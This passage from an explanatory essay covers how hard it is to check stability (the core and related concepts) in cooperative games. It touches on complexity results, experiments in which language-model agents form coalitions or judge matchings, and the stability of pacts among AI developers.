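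The farsighted core consists of the divisions that no other division indirectly dominates. In this game it is empty, because every division other than (5, 15, 25) already has a blocking pair. Two steps of foresight are therefore enough to undo the only stable agreement. A weakness of the definition is that it lets player a, when leaving with nothing, decide that b receives 0 and c receives 45, and it is hard to see why b would accept that.

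A set of divisions is a farsighted stable set if no division in it indirectly dominates another and every division outside it is indirectly dominated by one inside. The division (10, 10, 25) forms such a set on its own. Under any other division, at least one player receives less than in (10, 10, 25). If that player is a or b, they can leave for (0, 0, 45), and a and b then complete the chain to (10, 10, 25). If it is c, then c moves first to (0, 45, 0), a moves to (0, 0, 45), and a and b again complete the chain. Players b and c together receive only 35 in (10, 10, 25) and could earn 40 as a pair, but if they leave, further moves can lead back to (10, 10, 25).

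Chwe considered this concept too exclusive and proposed a more permissive one, the largest consistent set. Under this concept, a deviation is deterred if it might end badly for at least one deviator. A division x belongs to the set if, after any deviation from x, either the resulting division or one that indirectly dominates it is in the set and leaves at least one deviator no better off than under x. Whether x is in the set therefore depends on which other divisions are in it.

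Zhan and colleagues assume that players can calculate any single coalition's worth in polynomial time. Their results compare with those for the core as follows.

| Concept | Checking an imputation | Deciding whether any imputation qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Core | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Farsighted core | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
| Farsighted stable set | DP-complete | At least one always does |
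| Largest consistent set | Undecidable | At least one always does |

A problem in DP combines a question in NP with one in coNP. An example is whether the largest group of mutual friends in a network has exactly 300 members. The answer is "yes" only if a group of 300 exists and no group of 301 does. The first condition is easy to confirm from a list of names, but the second has no known short proof.

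An undecidable problem is one that no algorithm can solve correctly in every case, even with unlimited time. For the largest consistent set, neither faster computers nor a proof that P = NP would give players a method that works for every game, although players might still find the answer for a particular game. Zhan and colleagues announced this undecidability result in a two-page abstract that does not include the proof.

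A similar question arises for the oldest concept of this kind, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's stable set. It has the same two conditions as the farsighted stable set but uses only direct deviations. William Lucas found a game with no stable set. Deng and Papadimitriou pointed out that it was not clear whether any algorithm, however slow, could decide which games have one. They report a proof by Sam Buss that no algorithm can decide all statements of the same logical form, but this does not settle the question for statements about stable sets.

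These results raise two difficulties for the bounded-rationality argument. The concepts that answer the objection that the core is short-sighted are no easier to check than the core, and the most permissive of them is much harder. However, limited players can often see two moves ahead, as a does in the example, so the core's simpler model of them may leave out moves they would make.

### What the hardness rests on in December 2026

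No published proof had settled P versus NP by late November 2026. *AI's assault on the impossible* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described rumours at that time that AI companies were holding back major results on encryption. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP are different, but opinions on how soon anyone will prove it have shifted quickly. In June, *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the Computational Complexity blog, argued that nobody had a viable approach and predicted that no human or machine would find a proof in the author's lifetime. The proof that VP ≠ VNP followed in November. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains that, according to this result, no polynomial-size sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a close relative of the determinant.

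A proof that P = NP would mean that some polynomial-time method can check every agreement in every graph game, but players might still be unable to use it. Basu and Sabin quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who says that encryption would likewise become breakable in theory but not necessarily in practice. A proof that P ≠ NP would confirm that every polynomial-time method fails on some graph games, but a particular group could not learn from it whether its own game is one of them.

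In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which turned out to be false. Under the hypothesis, there is some α > 0 such that no method solves every 3-SAT problem with n variables in 2^(αn) steps. The methods known before October 2026 were consistent with this. The fastest took about 1.307^n steps, or about 4 × 10^11 for 100 variables, compared with 10^30 for trying every assignment.

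Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted the hypothesis. The notation 2^o(n) means that for any α > 0, however small, the algorithm takes less than 2^(αn) time once n is large enough. The algorithm also counts the satisfying assignments. An internal Claude model found its core on 16 October without human input. OpenAI announced its own refutation on 26 October, the same day as Anthropic. According to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*, OpenAI's algorithm also counts solutions, works for conditions of any fixed length, and needs only polynomial memory.

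Core membership remains coNP-complete, because the proof uses polynomial-time translations between problems, none of which depends on the hypothesis. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* points out that the new running time is not polynomial. A function can grow more slowly than an exponential and still much faster than a polynomial. For example, 2^√n grows more slowly than 2^(αn) for every α > 0, but at n = 10,000 it is about 10^30, while n³ is 10^12.

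The stronger claim that checking an agreement must take exponential time is no longer supported. The usual argument for it starts from 3-SAT problems in which the number of conditions is proportional to the number of variables, n. Standard translations turn such a problem into a MAX-CUT problem, and then into a graph game whose number of players is also proportional to n. If players could check every graph game in 2^o(n) steps, they could also solve 3-SAT in 2^o(n) steps. The hypothesis ruled out solving 3-SAT that quickly, but nothing rules it out now.

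Such a check may still not exist for every graph game. To use the new algorithms, players have to translate their game into a 3-SAT problem. If each player has only a few edges, and the weights and payments are small whole numbers, the translation needs a number of variables proportional to n, and the check takes 2^o(n) steps. But 100 players with an edge between every pair have 4,950 edges, and the usual translation needs at least one variable for each edge. Even if the exponent were only a tenth of the number of variables, the check would take at least 2^495 steps, while trying every coalition would take about 2^100.

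Many other results have the same gap. Anthropic estimates that more than 800 papers assumed the hypothesis, according to Geekweek Interia's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory* reports that Daniel Lokshtanov, an algorithms specialist, told WIRED that about 50 of his own papers could become irrelevant or need re-examination. The MIT theorist Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis for years, said in an interview in The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* that he felt vindicated.

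The new algorithms will make no practical difference to players checking an agreement. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats exhaustive search only above 10^10,000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm runs an exhaustive search below 10^(10^25) variables, according to Recht, who got this reading of the paper from ChatGPT. The universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. Geekweek Interia gives a threshold of 10 million variables but does not specify which algorithm it applies to. Even if that figure is right, an exhaustive search at that size would take 2^10,000,000 steps, a number with about three million digits, so an algorithm that was only slightly faster would be no more use to the players.

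## Can AI agents check their own coalitions?

So far, a coalition's prospects have been a single number, the amount it could earn by leaving. But software agents often have goals that do not reduce to a number, such as keeping a service running at all times. Whether a coalition can reach such a goal on its own may depend on everything the other agents do after it leaves. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2021) defines a core for such agents and analyzes how hard it is to check.

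### Programs with goals over time

A concurrent game has a finite set of states and goes on for infinitely many rounds. In each round, the agents choose actions at the same time, and their combined actions determine the next state. Each agent has a goal written in linear temporal logic, which extends ordinary logic with statements about time. For example, G p means p is true in every round from now on, and F p means p is true now or in some later round. The goal G(request → F answer) therefore means every request eventually gets an answer.

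An agent either reaches its goal or fails, so each outcome divides the agents into winners and losers, and there is no payoff to share. A coalition blocks an outcome if all its members lose under it but have a joint strategy that would make them all win, whatever the other agents do. The core is the set of outcomes that no coalition blocks.

Suppose agent 1 controls a switch p, agent 2 controls a switch q, and both agents want both switches on forever. If both keep their switches off, the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Neither agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, because the other switch would still be off. But the outcome is not in the core, because the two agents together can turn both switches on and leave them on. In every core outcome of this game, both agents reach their goal.

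Gutierrez and colleagues express the core in ATL*, a logic with an operator for what coalitions can force. The formula ⟨⟨C⟩⟩φ means that coalition C has a joint strategy that makes φ true whatever the others do. An outcome is in the core exactly when

⟨⟨L⟩⟩(every member of L reaches its goal) is false for every coalition L of losers.

In the switch game, ⟨⟨{1, 2}⟩⟩G(p ∧ q) is true, but the formula is false if the coalition contains only agent 1 or only agent 2. The pair therefore blocks every outcome in which both agents lose. This translation lets us use a model checker, a program that tests whether a system satisfies a formula, to answer questions about the core.

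The core of such a game is never empty. From any outcome, if some coalition of losers can guarantee all its members' goals, it adopts a strategy that does so, and its members then win whatever the other agents do. We repeat this step with the agents that still lose. Each step adds at least one permanent winner, so after at most n steps no coalition of losers can guarantee its goals.

### What makes the check expensive

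Knowing that a core outcome exists does not make a given outcome easy to check. The complexity of the main questions is as follows.

| Question | One agent | Two or more agents |
|---|---|---|
| Can this coalition guarantee all its members' goals? | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Is this outcome in the core? | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Does some core outcome, or every one, have a given property? | PSPACE-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete |
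| Does this joint strategy block this outcome? | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with memory polynomial in the length of the input, however long it takes. It includes all of NP and coNP. 2EXPTIME allows running times such as 2^(2^n), which is about 10^308 for n = 10. It has been proven that no exponential-time method can solve a 2EXPTIME-complete problem, so agents would have no fast check for such a problem even if P = NP.

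The check is hard because it requires working out what a single coalition can force, a problem that reaches its full worst-case complexity with only two agents. The time needed grows doubly exponentially with the length of the goals, so agents with short goals may still manage the check. The number of coalitions is not the obstacle, because Gutierrez and colleagues describe a game by listing the next state for every combination of actions. If each of n agents has at least two actions, there are at least 2^n combinations, so the description is already longer than a list of the coalitions.

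Confirming an objection is also harder than in a graph game, where one comparison between a coalition's worth and its payments is enough. Here, the members of a blocking coalition must show that their joint strategy succeeds whatever the outsiders do.

### Empty threats and average payoffs

Because a departure has to succeed in the worst case, a threat that nobody has a reason to carry out can keep an outcome in the core. Suppose two agents each choose *a* or *b*. If both choose *a*, only agent 1 reaches its goal. If agent 1 chooses *a* and agent 2 chooses *b*, only agent 2 does. If agent 1 chooses *b*, both fail. The outcome in which both choose *a* is in the core, because agent 1 could respond to agent 2's switch by choosing *b* too. But agent 1 would gain nothing by doing so, because once agent 2 switches, agent 1 fails whichever action it chooses.

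Gutierrez and colleagues therefore propose a stronger core, in which a response by the outsiders counts only if all the original winners still win. Agent 1 has no such response, so agent 2 now blocks the outcome. Core membership remains 2EXPTIME-complete under this definition, but a stable outcome is no longer guaranteed to exist. One always exists with two or three agents, but a computer search found four-agent games in which every outcome has a blocking coalition.

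Agents may also care about how much they earn on average per round. In one example with three agents, the system can settle into any of three states, where the agents earn (2, 1, 0), (0, 2, 1) or (1, 0, 2) in every round. If the agents plan to settle at (2, 1, 0), agents 2 and 3 can each earn 1 more by forcing (0, 2, 1). Agents 1 and 3 can then each earn 1 more by forcing (1, 0, 2), and agents 1 and 2 can do the same by forcing a return to (2, 1, 0). The core is therefore empty, as in Serrano's parliament.

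When agents with average payoffs choose their actions by looking only at the current state, core membership is coNP-complete, as it is for graph games. The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT, with one agent for each condition in the formula. The proposed outcome pays every agent 0. The agents could instead travel around a loop that has a "true" branch and a "false" branch for each variable. An agent earns something only on branches that satisfy its condition, so a route benefits every agent if and only if it corresponds to a satisfying assignment. Only the grand coalition could block the proposed outcome, because any agent can stop the others from using the loop. The agents therefore know which coalition to examine, and the problem is hard only because they must find its plan.

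### Agents that choose their groups

Language-model agents rarely have goals in temporal logic. More often, they have to sort themselves into teams, and each cares about who is on its own team. Hedonic games model this situation. Each player ranks the coalitions it could belong to and doesn't care how the remaining players group themselves. An outcome divides all the players into separate coalitions.

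A grouping is core-stable if no coalition could leave and make all its members strictly better off. It is Nash-stable if no single agent would rather join another existing group or work alone. With n agents, testing Nash stability takes about n² comparisons at most, because we compare each agent's group with at most n alternatives. Testing core stability involves checking up to 2^n − 1 coalitions.

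Passing one test does not guarantee passing the other. Suppose four agents a, b, c and d have these pairwise weights: 3 for a and c, 2 for a and b, 2 for c and d, −2 for a and d, −2 for b and c, and 0 for b and d. An agent's payoff is the sum of its weights with the other members of its group. If the groups are {a, b} and {c, d}, every agent gets 2. Agent a would get only 3 − 2 = 1 by joining c and d, and c would get only 1 by joining a and b. Any other move by a single agent would leave it with even less, so the grouping is Nash-stable. But a and c can leave together and get 3 each.

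A weak agent may want to join a strong one that prefers to work alone. If both work alone, the grouping is not Nash-stable, because the weak agent would prefer to join the strong one. It is core-stable, however, because the strong agent would not agree to form the pair.

Games with pairwise weights of this kind are called additively separable. They resemble graph games, except that each agent keeps its own sum and cannot transfer any of it. Hanaka, Köhler and Lampis (2024), in *Core Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games of Low Treewidth*, explain that checking whether a given grouping is core-stable is coNP-complete, and deciding whether any core-stable grouping exists is Σ₂ᴾ-complete. Σ₂ᴾ contains questions of the form "is there an A such that, for every B, ...". Here A is a grouping, B is a coalition, and the condition is that B does not block A. The problem is easier in graph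 games because an empty core always has a certificate of at most n coalitions. That certificate relies on players dividing the total payoff freely, so it has no counterpart here.

### Why a simple network may not help

For games with transferable payoffs, a small treewidth makes the check fast. For games without them, Hanaka and colleagues proved that checking core stability remains coNP-complete even if every edge touches at least one of just two agents, which means the treewidth is at most 2.

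The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two parts with equal sums. In an example with the list 1, 2, 3, agent x currently gets 9 from one partner, and agent y gets 3 from another. Three helpers, numbered 1, 2 and 3, work alone and get nothing. The weight between x and y is 6.1. Each helper's weight with x is its number plus 0.1, and its weight with y is minus its number. A helper that joins both x and y therefore gets 0.1, more than it gets alone.

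Agent x gains by leaving with y only if the helpers' numbers add up to at least 3, and y gains only if they add up to at most 3. A blocking coalition therefore needs helpers whose numbers add up to exactly 3, half the total. Helper 3 alone meets this condition, and so do helpers 1 and 2 together. With a long list of large numbers, finding such a set is NP-hard.

If payoffs were transferable, a coalition could share out its total gain, so the table for each bag would need only one number for each choice of members. Here every member has to gain, so the table must record separate totals for x and y, and large weights can produce exponentially many combinations. If the weights are small whole numbers, the check takes polynomial time for any fixed treewidth. It is also fast for any weights if the graph is a tree, or if the treewidth is small and each agent has only a few partners.

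Finding a core-stable grouping takes longer. Hanaka and colleagues' algorithm takes time doubly exponential in the treewidth and the number of partners per agent, even when both are small.

Agents could also guard only against small coalitions leaving. That makes a proposed grouping quick to check, but finding one that no coalition of three or fewer agents would leave is still NP-complete.

### An experiment with six language-model agents

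In *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) let six agents sort themselves into groups to answer questions that required mathematics, factual knowledge and logic. Two agents ran on GPT-4, two on Claude 3 Opus and two on Llama 3 70B, all 2024 versions. In each round, each agent decided whether it would rather be in another group, and one agent could move. An episode ended when no agent wanted to move, or after 30 rounds.

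The experiment compared several ways of choosing, with 400 episodes for each. The plain prompt asked for a preference, while chain-of-thought prompting had the model reason step by step first. The structured prompt told the model to list the members' skills, look for gaps, estimate the group's performance and the cost of coordination, and then choose.

| How the agents chose | Episodes counted as Nash-stable | Same preference when asked again |
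|---|---|---|
| At random | 28.3% | – |
| Plain prompt | 41.8% | 64% |
| Highest immediate payoff | 52.1% | 71% |
| Chain of thought | 58.4% | 74% |
| Majority of several chains of thought | 62.7% | 79% |
| Structured prompt | 73.2% | 86% |

These figures cover moves by one agent at a time. Each of the six agents answered questions about roughly five alternatives, so about 30 questions covered the whole group. Guo and colleagues did not test whether several agents would leave together, although six agents can form only 63 coalitions.

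The test also relied on the agents' stated preferences, so agents that always preferred to stay would have passed every time, however much they could have earned elsewhere. Guo and colleagues conclude that consistent preferences matter most for stability, because the two columns of percentages rise together almost perfectly. But both columns come from asking agents which group they prefer, so their correlation is weak evidence that the groups were stable.

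### What the published payoffs imply

Guo and colleagues also give a formula for each group's worth, which makes an independent check possible. For each of the three skills, take the highest score in the group. The worth of group S is the average of these three scores minus a coordination cost:

v(S) = average best score − 0.15 × |S|^1.3,

where |S| is the number of members. Each member receives an equal share.

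The strongest agent's scores of 0.68, 0.73 and 0.76 average 0.72, so it earns 0.72 − 0.15 = 0.57 working alone. The weakest of the six earns 0.51 alone. A pair has a coordination cost of 0.37, so even with perfect scores each member would get less than 0.32. With the agents' actual scores, the best pair gives each member 0.19 and the best trio 0.04, and every larger group has negative worth.

Every agent therefore earns more alone than in any group. Having all six agents work alone is the only Nash-stable grouping and the only core-stable one, and finding it requires no search.

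Working alone is the only stable outcome under the published payoffs, but the agents in the experiment often formed groups. According to the appendices, they formed 2.8 groups on average, with 2.1 members each. If these are averages over final groupings, at most 36% of episodes can have ended with every agent alone, and only if all the others ended with one group of six. So at least about half of the episodes in the 73.2% were not stable under those payoffs. The appendices also give results for four other coordination costs. Working alone is the only stable outcome in all four, but the average group still had between 1.7 and 2.5 members.

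The comparison conditions do not fit the formula either. Six agents can form 203 groupings, so if each grouping is equally likely, random grouping should be stable about 0.5% of the time instead of 28.3%. Agents that always choose the highest immediate payoff should end up alone in every episode, yet only 52.1% of their episodes counted as stable. Guo and colleagues also report that an agent's payoffs in different groups are either equal or at least 0.082 apart, but by the formula, the strongest agent earns 0.182 with one possible partner and 0.185 with another.

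One likely reason for the mismatch is that the structured prompt tells agents to estimate performance and coordination costs themselves. In an episode that Guo and colleagues present as a success, the strongest agent left its one-member coalition to join two other agents because its skill in mathematics would complement their factual knowledge. Under the formula, this move cut its payoff from 0.57 to 0.04.

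The percentages therefore show how often all six agents preferred to stay where they were, which the structured prompt made more common among models from 2024. The groups' answers were also more accurate with the structured prompt (81% correct) than with the plain one (72%), so the prompt may have improved teamwork. But these results are not evidence that language-model agents can find stable coalitions.

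It is also unclear which games the percentages describe. Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), gives the same three figures for plain, chain-of-thought and structured prompts, but attributes them to games with 4, 8 and 16 agents. In the earlier paper, the structured prompt scored 82.3% with 4 agents, 64.8% with 8 and 57.2% with 10. For the three sizes in the thesis to average 73.2%, the score with 16 agents would have to be 72.5%, even though scores in the earlier paper fell as the number of agents rose. The thesis explicitly excludes departures by subgroups.

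### Agents with overlapping skills

An operator can use a router, a program that decides which agents work on each task, instead of letting agents choose their own groups. *Dynamic Coalition Formation and Communication Pricing in Skill-Based Agentic AI Systems* (Eslami, 2026) proposes a router that keeps adding the most useful remaining agent until the next one would add more overhead than value. In a simulation with eight candidates, it used about two agents per task and achieved 99.5% of the best possible value, compared with 38.8% when all eight took part. Its result fell as low as 66% of the best possible value when its estimates were noisy or agents made one another more useful. The simulation used made-up skill scores and no language models.

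Eslami assumes that agents' skills overlap, so each agent adds less to a larger team than to a smaller one. This is the opposite of convexity, so the theorem that the Shapley value lies in the core of every convex game does not apply. Eslami leaves open whether the core of this game is ever non-empty, except in the trivial case where skills do not overlap.

If a team with no members is worth 0, the core is empty whenever any skills overlap. Each agent adds at most its stand-alone worth when it joins others, so all of them together earn at most the sum of their stand-alone worths. A core division must give every agent at least its stand-alone worth, which requires at least that sum. So a core division can exist only if the total equals the sum exactly, and then no agent's contribution ever shrinks. For example, if two agents can earn 1 each alone but only 1.5 together, no division of 1.5 gives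 each agent at least 1.

This assumes that agents could earn their stand-alone worths by leaving. If a customer needs one answer and will pay only one of the two agents, the agents cannot both count on earning 1 elsewhere. The operator then has to work out what each coalition could guarantee itself in competition with the others, which may be much less than the value of its work.

### Can models find a coalition that would leave?

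The simplest joint departure involves two agents. In a one-to-one matching market, such as one that pairs mentors with students, each participant ranks the people on the other side. A pair blocks a matching if both would rather have each other than their current partners. With n people on each side, a program can check every pair in about n² steps.

*Matching Markets Meet LLMs* (2025) tested whether language models could tell if a given matching was stable. Models without extended reasoning called about 80% of matchings unstable whether or not a blocking pair existed, so their answers carried almost no information. These models often misread the rankings and named blocking pairs that did not exist. The number of blocking pairs also affected models trained to reason at length.

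A newer model did better at finding stable matchings, at least in small markets. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on rankings with ties, which can create blocking pairs that a standard matching procedure overlooks. The model first produced a matching with a standard procedure, then looked for blocking pairs and swapped partners to remove them. The result met the required standard of stability, or a stricter one, in 56 of 60 attempts on small markets but only 19 of 60 on harder problems, where another 25 attempts produced no readable matching. A short program can check every pair without such errors, so agents that can run code can check stability more reliably that way than by reasoning through the rankings.

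Larger coalitions require a search. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) uses language models in this search to divide credit among web pages that contributed to an AI-generated answer. The worth of a set of pages is the quality of the answer a model could write from those pages alone. Like the solver method described earlier, the procedure adds one coalition at a time, each receiving less credit than it is worth, but a language model suggests which coalition to add. The procedure approximated the least core with about a tenth as many model calls as the alternatives.

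Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing joint departures, although the pages do not decide whether to leave. Because the search is incomplete, finding no underpaid coalition does not prove that the division is stable.

The worths are another weak point, because the system has to estimate them. Harris and colleagues show that mistakes about very few coalitions can make a stable division look impossible. Suppose there are 20 pages, and an answer requires all ten pages in group A. Giving all the credit to those ten pages is stable. Now suppose the estimate also counts the ten pages in group B as enough for an answer. It is wrong only about coalitions that contain all of B but not all of A, which make up about 0.1% of the total. But A and B now both appear to be worth 1, and there is only 1 to divide between them, so under any division one of them seems underpaid by at least ½.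 (The published example requires all of A "and" all of B, but its result needs "or".)

### Votes, vetoes and bonds

Some rules for making agreements spare agents the search for blocking coalitions. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), three representatives, all played by the same language model, voted on a single offer. If any of them rejected it, each group received a fixed fallback payoff. No coalition smaller than all three could secure more than the fallback payoffs, so a voter only had to compare the offer with its own group's fallback.

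Copies of Qwen3-Next-80B made no mistakes that mattered when voting on offers. They approved all 37 offers that helped everybody, and whenever a group would have lost points under an offer, its representative voted no. The proposer did much worse. Two of the four plans benefited everyone, so choosing at random would have produced about 30 such offers in 60 games, but the proposer made only six. Showing it how many groups would gain under each plan raised the number to 31.

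Majority rule lets two representatives act together against the third. In an earlier set of games with GPT-4.1, majorities passed 15 of 24 offers, all at one group's expense. Under unanimity, only two offers passed, and both helped everyone. The veto protected each agent from the other two, but it also left most games without an agreement.

Other experiments on coalitions of language-model agents measure different things. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), a mediator suggests compromises, and in the basic model agents vote for a suggestion if it is closer to their ideal than their current coalition's position. This tests only the joint moves that the mediator suggests. *Digital Pantheon* (2026) simulates talks to form a Belgian government, with agents representing the political parties. It compares the resulting agreement with the one that the real parties adopted,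 which tests how realistic the simulation is, not whether some of the parties could do better without the others.

Software agents can also discourage departures that they fail to foresee. *Does the grand coalition form?* (2026) points out that they can cheaply put money in escrow or post bonds that they lose if they leave, whereas no outside mechanism can hold sovereign states to an agreement. In the earlier game where four agents divide their earnings as (2, 2, 4, 4), a and b would gain 1 between them by leaving together. If each had posted a bond of 0.6, they would lose 1.2 in total, which is more than they would gain.

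The agents still need to know how large the bonds should be. To find out whether a given bond is large enough, they must check the agreement with a tolerance per member, which Deng and Papadimitriou proved is as hard as checking it without one. Very large bonds would make this calculation unnecessary, but they would also trap agents in an agreement that had become bad for them. A coalition that nobody leaves can also be bad for outsiders. If the agents set prices for competing companies, the grand coalition is a cartel, and bonds that hold it together hurt the companies' customers.

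## What would AI developers need to know to check a pact among themselves?

A pact among AI developers would have so few parties that computing power would not be an obstacle to checking it. Six companies can form only 63 coalitions, which a laptop can check instantly, but someone would first have to supply the worth of each coalition.

A pact among AI developers could realistically have six members. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. They agreed to monitor their most advanced models, and to have an internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee check that the monitoring works. The accord is an example only of the size of such a group, because it is voluntary and divides no earnings,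 so it contains no imputation to test.

### Worths that are only estimates

Nobody knows exactly what two AI companies would earn if they left a pact together, because they have never tried. Suppose the group has an estimate e(S) of each coalition's worth, and each estimate may be wrong by up to δ in either direction. If the group knows its own total, v(N), a division is certain to be stable when

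x(S) ≥ e(S) + δ for every coalition S other than the grand coalition.

A coalition that receives less than e(S) − δ certainly blocks. If no coalition certainly blocks but some coalition receives an amount between these two limits, developers cannot tell from the estimates whether the division is stable.

In the earlier convex game worth 72, the Shapley value is (19, 24, 29). The coalition with the smallest margin is b and c, who together receive 53 and could earn 40 on their own, a margin of 13. If the coalitions' worths are estimates, this division is safe as long as none of them is off by more than 13. The division (16, 22, 34) is safe for errors of up to 16. No division is safe for larger errors, because tolerating errors of up to δ requires giving a at least δ and b and c together at least 40 + δ, and the total of 40 + 2δ exceeds 72 when δ is more than 16.

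The margin must come from the gains from working together. If six companies expect to earn 10 each on their own and each estimate may be off by 1, they need a total of at least 66, rather than 60, to be certain that a division is stable. In the game where the three players earn only 45, the one stable division pays each pair exactly its worth, so even a tiny possible error leaves the players unsure whether it is stable.

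*Payoff distribution in robust coalitional games on time-varying networks* (Raja and Grammatico, 2020) defines the robust core as the set of divisions that stay in the core whatever the coalitions' true worths turn out to be. When the worth of the full group, v(N), is fixed, the robust core is the core of the game in which every other coalition has its highest possible worth. The paper considers a fixed v(N) realistic because the full group learns what it earns once it has formed, while the earnings of smaller groups remain a guess.

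### When the total is uncertain too

Companies that invest together usually have to agree on shares before they know how much they will earn. *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (Sakr, Araldo and colleagues, 2025) studies a network operator and several service providers that jointly pay for computing equipment close to mobile users. They pay at the start and collect uncertain revenue over five years.

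Sakr and colleagues take their definition of the robust core from Doan and Nguyen (2014), *Robust Newsvendor Games with Ambiguity in Demand Distributions*. It divides the total by fractions instead of fixed amounts. The fractions are in the robust core if, in every possible outcome, each coalition's share is at least what it would have earned alone in that outcome. Sakr and colleagues argue that this is too strict for investors, who always take some risk. They relax it by calculating a lower bound on the probability that a stable division exists.

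The calculation starts from the expected worths, takes a division in the core and finds the coalition with the smallest margin. This gives a threshold t such that a stable division exists as long as every provider's total revenue differs from its expected value by less than t. If a provider's revenue has standard deviation s, the probability that it stays within the threshold is at least 1 − s²/t². Multiplying these lower bounds for all the providers gives a lower bound on the probability that a stable division exists.

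With five providers, a threshold of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, each factor is 0.96 and the bound is about 82%. The bound falls to 24% with a standard deviation of 5 and to zero with 10, although the true probability may be much higher. In simulations, the bound reached 100% when the providers were of similar size. When revenues varied widely, the bound could be too low to be useful, even though the investment was likely to be profitable for everyone.

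AI developers could not simply copy this calculation. Multiplying the probabilities requires the providers' revenues to be independent. Sakr and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that the providers have different users, but AI developers compete for many of the same customers, and a change in chip prices or regulation would affect them all. The model also assumes that nobody can install the equipment without the network operator, so a coalition of service providers alone is worth nothing, whereas developers that can each train their own models have more to gain by leaving. The probabilities may also be guesses. *Distributionally robust stability of payoff allocations in stochastic coalitional games* (2023) addresses this problem by requiring stability under a range of probability distributions.

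### What the others do after a departure

Suppose three developers earn 12 together under a pact and take 4 each. Any pair would earn 7 between them. A developer that left alone would earn 5 if the other two stayed together and 3 if they split up.

No pair wants to leave, because its members already receive 8 between them. A single developer that expects the other two to split up also stays, since it would earn 3 alone and receives 4 in the pact. But if it expects them to stay together, it leaves to earn 5. No other division would prevent this, because each of the three developers would need 5, and they have only 12 to share rather than 15.

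These numbers could fit a pact to hold back from a costly race, where a company that leaves gains most if its rivals keep holding back. In a pact to pool research, a company that leaves might instead gain least if the others stay, because it would face stronger competition if they kept pooling theirs.

Game theorists describe such cases with a partition function, which gives a coalition's worth for every way the outsiders might group themselves. For six companies, that takes 674 numbers instead of 63. A computer can still check them instantly, but someone has to estimate each one.

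To define a core for such a game, we have to decide how a leaver expects the others to group themselves. *Partition function form games with probabilistic beliefs* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2026) reviews the usual assumptions and adds one in which the leaver assigns a probability to each possible grouping. In the example, these assumptions give the following results.

| What a leaver expects the others to do | What one developer expects to earn alone | Is 4 each stable? |
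|---|---|---|
| Choose the grouping that hurts it most | 3 | Yes |
| Split up | 3 | Yes |
| Form a single group | 5 | No |
| Settle on what is stable among themselves | 5 | No |
| Stay together with probability p | 3 + 2p | Only if p is at most ½ |

Expecting the worst matches the definition of v(S) as the most that S can guarantee itself. Under this definition the pact passes the test, but the developers might be wrong to rely on it. If one of them leaves, the other two earn 7 together and only 6 apart, so they have a reason to stay together. A developer that works this out will expect to earn 5 by leaving. The developers could remove this temptation with a clause that ends the pact for everybody if anyone leaves and bars the rest from signing a new one. Applying the clause would reduce the remaining two developers' combined earnings from 7 to 6, so it would need outside enforcement.

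*Expectation formation rules and the core of partition function games* (Bloch and van den Nouweland, 2014) looks for general principles that would single out one expectation. It proves that only the pessimistic rule guarantees that separate coalitions never lose by merging. Other principles lead to the projection rule, under which the remaining players keep their existing grouping. The pact with 4 each is stable under the pessimistic rule but not under the projection rule, so the developers would still have to choose between the principles.

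The choice of expectation sometimes makes no difference. If a leaver earned less than 4 whether or not the others stayed together, the pact would be stable under every expectation in the table. *Coalitional stability under myopic expectations and externalities* (2025) gives a general condition on players' preferences under which expectations about outsiders don't matter.

In a pact that shared earnings, the behaviour of companies that never joined could also change the worth of every coalition, including the grand coalition. Leaders of Microsoft, AMD and Palantir, for example, attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

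### Firms that guess by simple rules

A firm that leaves a group of six faces five others, which can group themselves in 52 ways. The firm may be unable to work out which grouping they will settle on. *Cooperative oligopoly games with boundedly rational firms* (Lekeas and Stamatopoulos, 2012) studies firms that use a rule of thumb instead. They treat all groupings as possible and give slightly more weight to those that are more profitable for the remaining firms.

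In their basic model, identical firms sell the same product, have no production costs, and face a price that falls in a straight line as total output rises. If all of them cooperate, they earn the profit of a monopoly. Call this profit 100, so that an equal division among six firms gives each about 16.7. What a firm expects from leaving alone depends on its guess:

- 8.2 if it expects the other five to compete separately
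- 17.9 if it uses the rule of thumb
- 44.4 if it expects the other five to stay together

Any division gives at least one firm 16.7 or less. Under the rule of thumb, that firm would leave, so the core is empty.

With 12 firms, an equal share is about 8.3 and a leaver that uses the same rule expects about 8.2, so the core is non-empty. The monopoly profit is the same for 12 firms as for six, but a leaver now expects to compete with more groups, so its expected profit falls faster than the equal share does. The model describes a price-fixing cartel, not an AI pact, but it shows that a small group can be easy to check and still unstable.

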